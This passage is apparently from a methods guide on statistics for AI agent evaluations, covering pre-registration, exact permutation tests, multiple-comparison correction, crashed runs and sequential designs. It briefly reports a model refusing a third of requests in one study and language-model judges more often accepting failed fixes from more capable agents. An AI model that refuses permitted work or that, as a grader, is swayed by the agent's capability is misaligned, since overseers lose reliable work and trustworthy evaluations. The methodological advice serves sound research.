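All of these choices are defensible if the evaluator makes them before seeing the results, but choosing afterwards is risky. Suppose the reminder has no effect, run rates are normal with equal spread, and each arm has four runs. An evaluator who computes both results and picks the more favourable one reports an effect about 14% of the time, the same rate as using the percentile interval alone. Requiring both methods to agree lowers the rate to 3%, the same as using the exact test alone.

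This suggests the following rule:

1. Before seeing results, name the independent unit, the run summary, the primary method and its level.
2. Report the other method too, whatever it gives.
3. If no primary method was named, claim only what both methods support.

The significance level needs to be stated because exact p-values can take only certain values. An evaluator could decide in advance to reject at 4/70 and accept a false positive rate of 5.7%. Someone who adopts that cutoff after getting 4/70 would probably have kept the usual one if the result had been 2/70, so the cutoff no longer controls the false positive rate.

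A dated log makes the rule easier to check. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) studied whether language models that grade coding agents can reliably compare successive versions of an agent. Li logged the date of each change to the plan and which results had been seen by then. The log is in a private repository, which Li admits offers weaker assurance than a public record with an independent timestamp. Ezaki and colleagues also froze their plans internally, without a public record.

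#### Does the rule waste power?

Requiring both methods to agree would miss some real effects. If the true effect is 0.40 and run rates are normal with the spread seen in the invented data, the percentile interval excludes zero in about 90% of evaluations, but the exact test rejects in only 57%. Requiring agreement therefore misses about a third of the effects that the interval alone would detect.

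Much of that difference comes from the interval's false positive rate of 14%. A t test with a true rate of 5% would detect the effect about 73% of the time, so the fair comparison is between 57% and 73%. An evaluator willing to assume normality can get 73% power by naming the t test in advance. Only an evaluator who named no method has to satisfy both methods. Adding a fifth run to each arm would also raise the exact test's power to roughly 80% without assuming normality.

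#### Should evaluators drop thresholds?

A more basic objection is that significance thresholds should be dropped. A p-value of 0.057 is hardly weaker evidence than one of 0.049, and treating them as opposite results makes disagreements between methods seem more important than they are. Comparing against zero is also arbitrary if a reduction of 0.02 would be too small to matter.

Much of this is right, and the rule works without a significance threshold. An evaluator can name the method and the interval's confidence level, then report the estimate, the interval and the p-value without calling anything significant. But choosing the method after seeing the results is still unsafe, because a reader who sees only the most favourable interval is misled even if the word "significant" never appears.

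Decisions also need a cutoff, though not necessarily 0.05. A reminder takes almost no effort to add, so a developer could reasonably adopt it on suggestive evidence if it does no harm elsewhere. A developer who plans to remove human oversight because the reminder seems to work should want much stronger evidence.

### A model report

Suppose the evaluator had named the exact test as the primary method. The invented result could be reported like this:

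> We tested whether a reminder of the rules reduces over-harvesting in a shared-resource game. Each arm had four runs of 20 rounds, and nothing carried over between runs. We analysed one number per run, the share of rounds in which the agent over-harvested. The rates were 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.60 with the reminder (mean 0.30) and 0.50, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.80 without it (mean 0.70), a reduction of 0.40. Our primary method, chosen before we made the runs, was an exact two-sided permutation test of whole runs at the 5% level. It gave p = 4/70 (0.057), and the lowest p-value possible with this design is 2/70. The matching permutation interval for the reduction, with 97.1% confidence, is −0.10 to 0.70. A percentile bootstrap of whole runs gave a nominal 95% interval of 0.175 to 0.60, which is probably too narrow with four runs per arm. We tested no other contrasts, and no runs crashed or were excluded.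 The evidence that the reminder reduces over-harvesting by this agent in this game is suggestive. The permutation interval extends from a small increase to a very large reduction, so we plan to test the reminder again on a new batch of runs.

Writing the p-value as 4/70 shows how many splits there were and how close it is to the smallest possible p-value. Listing every run's rate takes one line and lets readers see the overlap between the arms or try another method.

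Here is a faulty version of the same result:

> Across 160 rounds, reminding the agent of the rules cut over-harvesting by 57% (95% CI 18 to 60, p < 0.001). A permutation test showed a similar trend (p = 0.06). Reminders therefore curb over-harvesting by AI agents.

| Faulty wording | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| "Across 160 rounds" | The sample is eight runs. Rounds in the same run are not independent. |
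| "57%" with "18 to 60" | The 57% is relative to the rate without the reminder, but the interval is in percentage points, so it belongs to a difference of 40. |
| "p < 0.001" | This comes from counting rounds, whereas the interval comes from resampling runs. |
| "A similar trend (p = 0.06)" | The correct test did not reject, and the wording presents it as support. The rounding also hides the 70 splits. |
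| "AI agents" | The evaluation tested one agent in one game. |

The faulty version also leaves out the individual run rates, which method the evaluator chose in advance, how many contrasts were tested and whether any runs are missing.

### Several contrasts

Testing more contrasts raises the chance of a false positive. A common remedy is the *Holm correction*. With $m$ tests, it multiplies the smallest p-value by $m$, the next smallest by $m-1$ and so on, and never lets an adjusted p-value fall below the one before it.

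With few runs, this correction can make a significant result impossible. Suppose the invented evaluation had a third arm with a different reminder, and the evaluator compared each reminder with no reminder. With four runs per arm, the lowest p-value for either contrast is 2/70. Holm doubles it to 4/70, or 0.057, so neither contrast could be significant at the 0.05 level, even if the results in both reminder arms had no overlap with those in the no-reminder arm. With five runs per arm, the lowest p-value is 2/252, so a result could remain significant with up to six contrasts.

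An evaluator who can't add more runs can name one primary contrast and call the others secondary, as Agarwal and Jain did. The evaluator can also rank the contrasts by importance in advance, test them in that order at the full 5% level, and stop at the first test that fails to reject. This keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5% without adjusting the p-values. Mouseli and Moayedi made no correction and labelled their secondary analyses as descriptive, which is reasonable if readers can see how many there were.

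Intervals need the same correction for multiple contrasts as p-values. In the early stages of their work, Ezaki and colleagues used 97.5% intervals for two primary contrasts and 98.75% intervals for four. They point out that such extreme percentiles are imprecise with 12 matched differences. With four runs per arm, a 97.5% permutation interval would be unbounded, because the test's smallest possible p-value is above 0.025.

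In the later stages, the p-values were corrected for multiple comparisons, but the intervals were left at 95%. One of the ten comparisons tested what happened when Gemini's agents learned that another agent had successfully used the recovered server. The agents completed one fewer job on average, with an interval that excluded zero and an adjusted p-value of 0.31. Three other comparisons had much smaller p-values. If this one ranked fourth, the Holm correction multiplied its p-value by seven, so the uncorrected p-value was about 0.04. Reporting both values would save readers this calculation.

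### Crashed and excluded runs

A single missing run can change the conclusion of a small evaluation. Suppose the invented run that ended at 0.60 had crashed before producing a score. If the evaluator drops it, the contrast rises from 0.40 to 0.50, the two arms' scores no longer overlap, and the p-value falls from 4/70 (0.057) to 1/35 (0.029).

An evaluator can check how much the missing run matters by giving it the worst and best possible scores. If the agent had over-harvested in every round of that run, the contrast would be 0.30 and the p-value 18/70, or 0.26. If it had never over-harvested, the contrast would be 0.55 and the p-value 2/70, or 0.03. The conclusion therefore depends on how the missing run would have scored. In a large evaluation, one missing run may matter little. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* had one missing run among 1,080 in one arm, and counting it as a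 failure changed an effect from −8.52 to −8.53 points.

Common software makes missing runs easy to overlook. Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026), in *Rollout Cards*, audited 50 popular repositories for training and evaluating agents. None reports the number of failed, errored or skipped runs beside the headline score. The audit has 51 entries because it covers one repository in two parts. Of these entries, 31 drop failures without a visible count, 11 absorb catastrophic failures into the score, and 9 log failures elsewhere. The audit examined software rather than published papers, so some researchers who use these repositories may count failures themselves.

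The repositories also treat the same failure differently. When a scoring function crashes, one training library records a score of zero, which lowers the average, while another records a missing value, which the average may leave out. Masters and colleagues propose that researchers publish a "drops manifest" with each score, listing what the analysis left out and the filters it applied.

#### Rules for failures

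Whether to keep a failed run depends on why it failed. An agent's refusal, timeout or invalid answer is part of its behaviour and should count. If the network fails, the evaluator can repeat the run under a rule that does not depend on the result. Ezaki and colleagues treated refusals and invalid answers as decisions to wait. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 72 of 216 requests when the prompt included a private random number, and the researchers included those refusals when they reported the jobs completed. After communication failures, they repeated the request regardless of the content of any response. In total, they excluded 2,158 of 66,460 requests.

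A replacement rule can be fair and still leave the arms poorly matched. Rate limits interrupted the second set of attempts in Agarwal and Jain's experiment. Before repeating any, they decided to keep every attempt that had ended fairly and replace each of the others with its first fair repeat. As a result, 25 of the 30 baseline attempts in that set were originals, while all 30 with the real policies were later repeats. Any change in the model in between would affect the comparison of these two arms. The comparison of the real policies with the sham is safer because nearly all the attempts in both arms came from the first series of repeats.

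Sometimes a whole arm is incomplete. In Li's study, one of four models acting as judges stopped responding after 7,653 of 8,750 coding cases. Before reading any of the coding verdicts, Li decided to base the main analysis on the other three judges and report the fourth separately on the cases it had finished. Li had randomized the order of requests so that an interruption would not affect one agent more than another. Not all the failures were random, however. Another judge's first 15 came from only nine software problems, so Li also repeated the analysis without those problems.

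### Adding runs after an inconclusive result

Making more runs is a good next step after a result of p = 4/70, but testing the old and new runs together without accounting for the first test inflates the false positive rate.

Suppose many evaluators study a reminder that has no effect. Each makes four runs per arm, stops if the exact test rejects, and otherwise makes four more per arm and tests all 16 runs at the 5% level. About 3% get a false positive on the first test, and the second test raises the total to about 7%. In larger evaluations, where each test has a false positive rate close to 5%, two equally spaced tests give a total of about 8%, five give 14% and ten give 19%. An evaluator who continued indefinitely would eventually get a significant result.

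The risk is greater for someone who already has a promising result. If the reminder has no effect, the first contrast of 0.40 was due to chance, but the runs that produced it stay in the pooled data. By a rough normal calculation, adding four more runs per arm would then have about a 20% chance of bringing the pooled p-value below 0.05.

#### A separate batch

The simplest solution is to test the new runs on their own. The evaluator uses the first batch to form the hypothesis and the second to test it at the full 5% level, with a method fixed in advance. The evaluator should report both batches and can add a pooled estimate as a descriptive figure. That estimate will tend to be too high if the evaluator ran the second batch only because the first looked promising.

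For the same reason, the second batch should be large enough to detect an effect smaller than 0.40. Detecting an effect of 0.20, for example, would take the 14 runs per arm calculated earlier.

Li followed this approach. In the main study, judges more often accepted failed software fixes from more capable agents. Li then committed to a plan for eight configurations of a different agent program and reported their results separately. The pattern appeared again, with an exact p-value of 0.000099 (4 of the 40,320 ways to order eight configurations). Both batches used the same 250 software problems, so Li does not claim that the result would hold for new problems.

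Keeping batches separate can also reveal that an effect is unstable. In an early batch, Ezaki and colleagues found that telling GPT-6 Luna's agents about a successful request raised their use of the recovered server from 27% to 98%. Missed deadlines fell from 29% to 18%. In a later batch under the same condition, 52% of the agents chose that server without being told. Telling them still raised its use to nearly 100%, but did not increase the number of jobs they completed.

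#### A planned second look

An evaluator who expects to need more runs can instead plan a *sequential design*, which sets the number of tests and the cutoff for each in advance. Suppose the evaluator plans to test after four runs per arm and again after eight. The first test can reject only at a p-value of 2/70, which uses 2.9 percentage points of the permitted 5%. That leaves 2.1 points for the second test, so it rejects only if the p-value for all 16 runs is 0.021 or lower. The chance of at least one false positive cannot exceed the sum of the two, so it stays at or below 5%. Standard sequential methods allow slightly less strict cutoffs by accounting for the overlap between the two sets of runs.

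The second test should treat the two batches as blocks and shuffle labels only within each. That gives 70 × 70 = 4,900 possible assignments, more than enough for a p-value below 0.021. The evaluator could stop early or use all 16 runs under this design, but has to adopt it before seeing the first result. After an unplanned look at p = 4/70, a valid test at the 5% level can use only the new runs.
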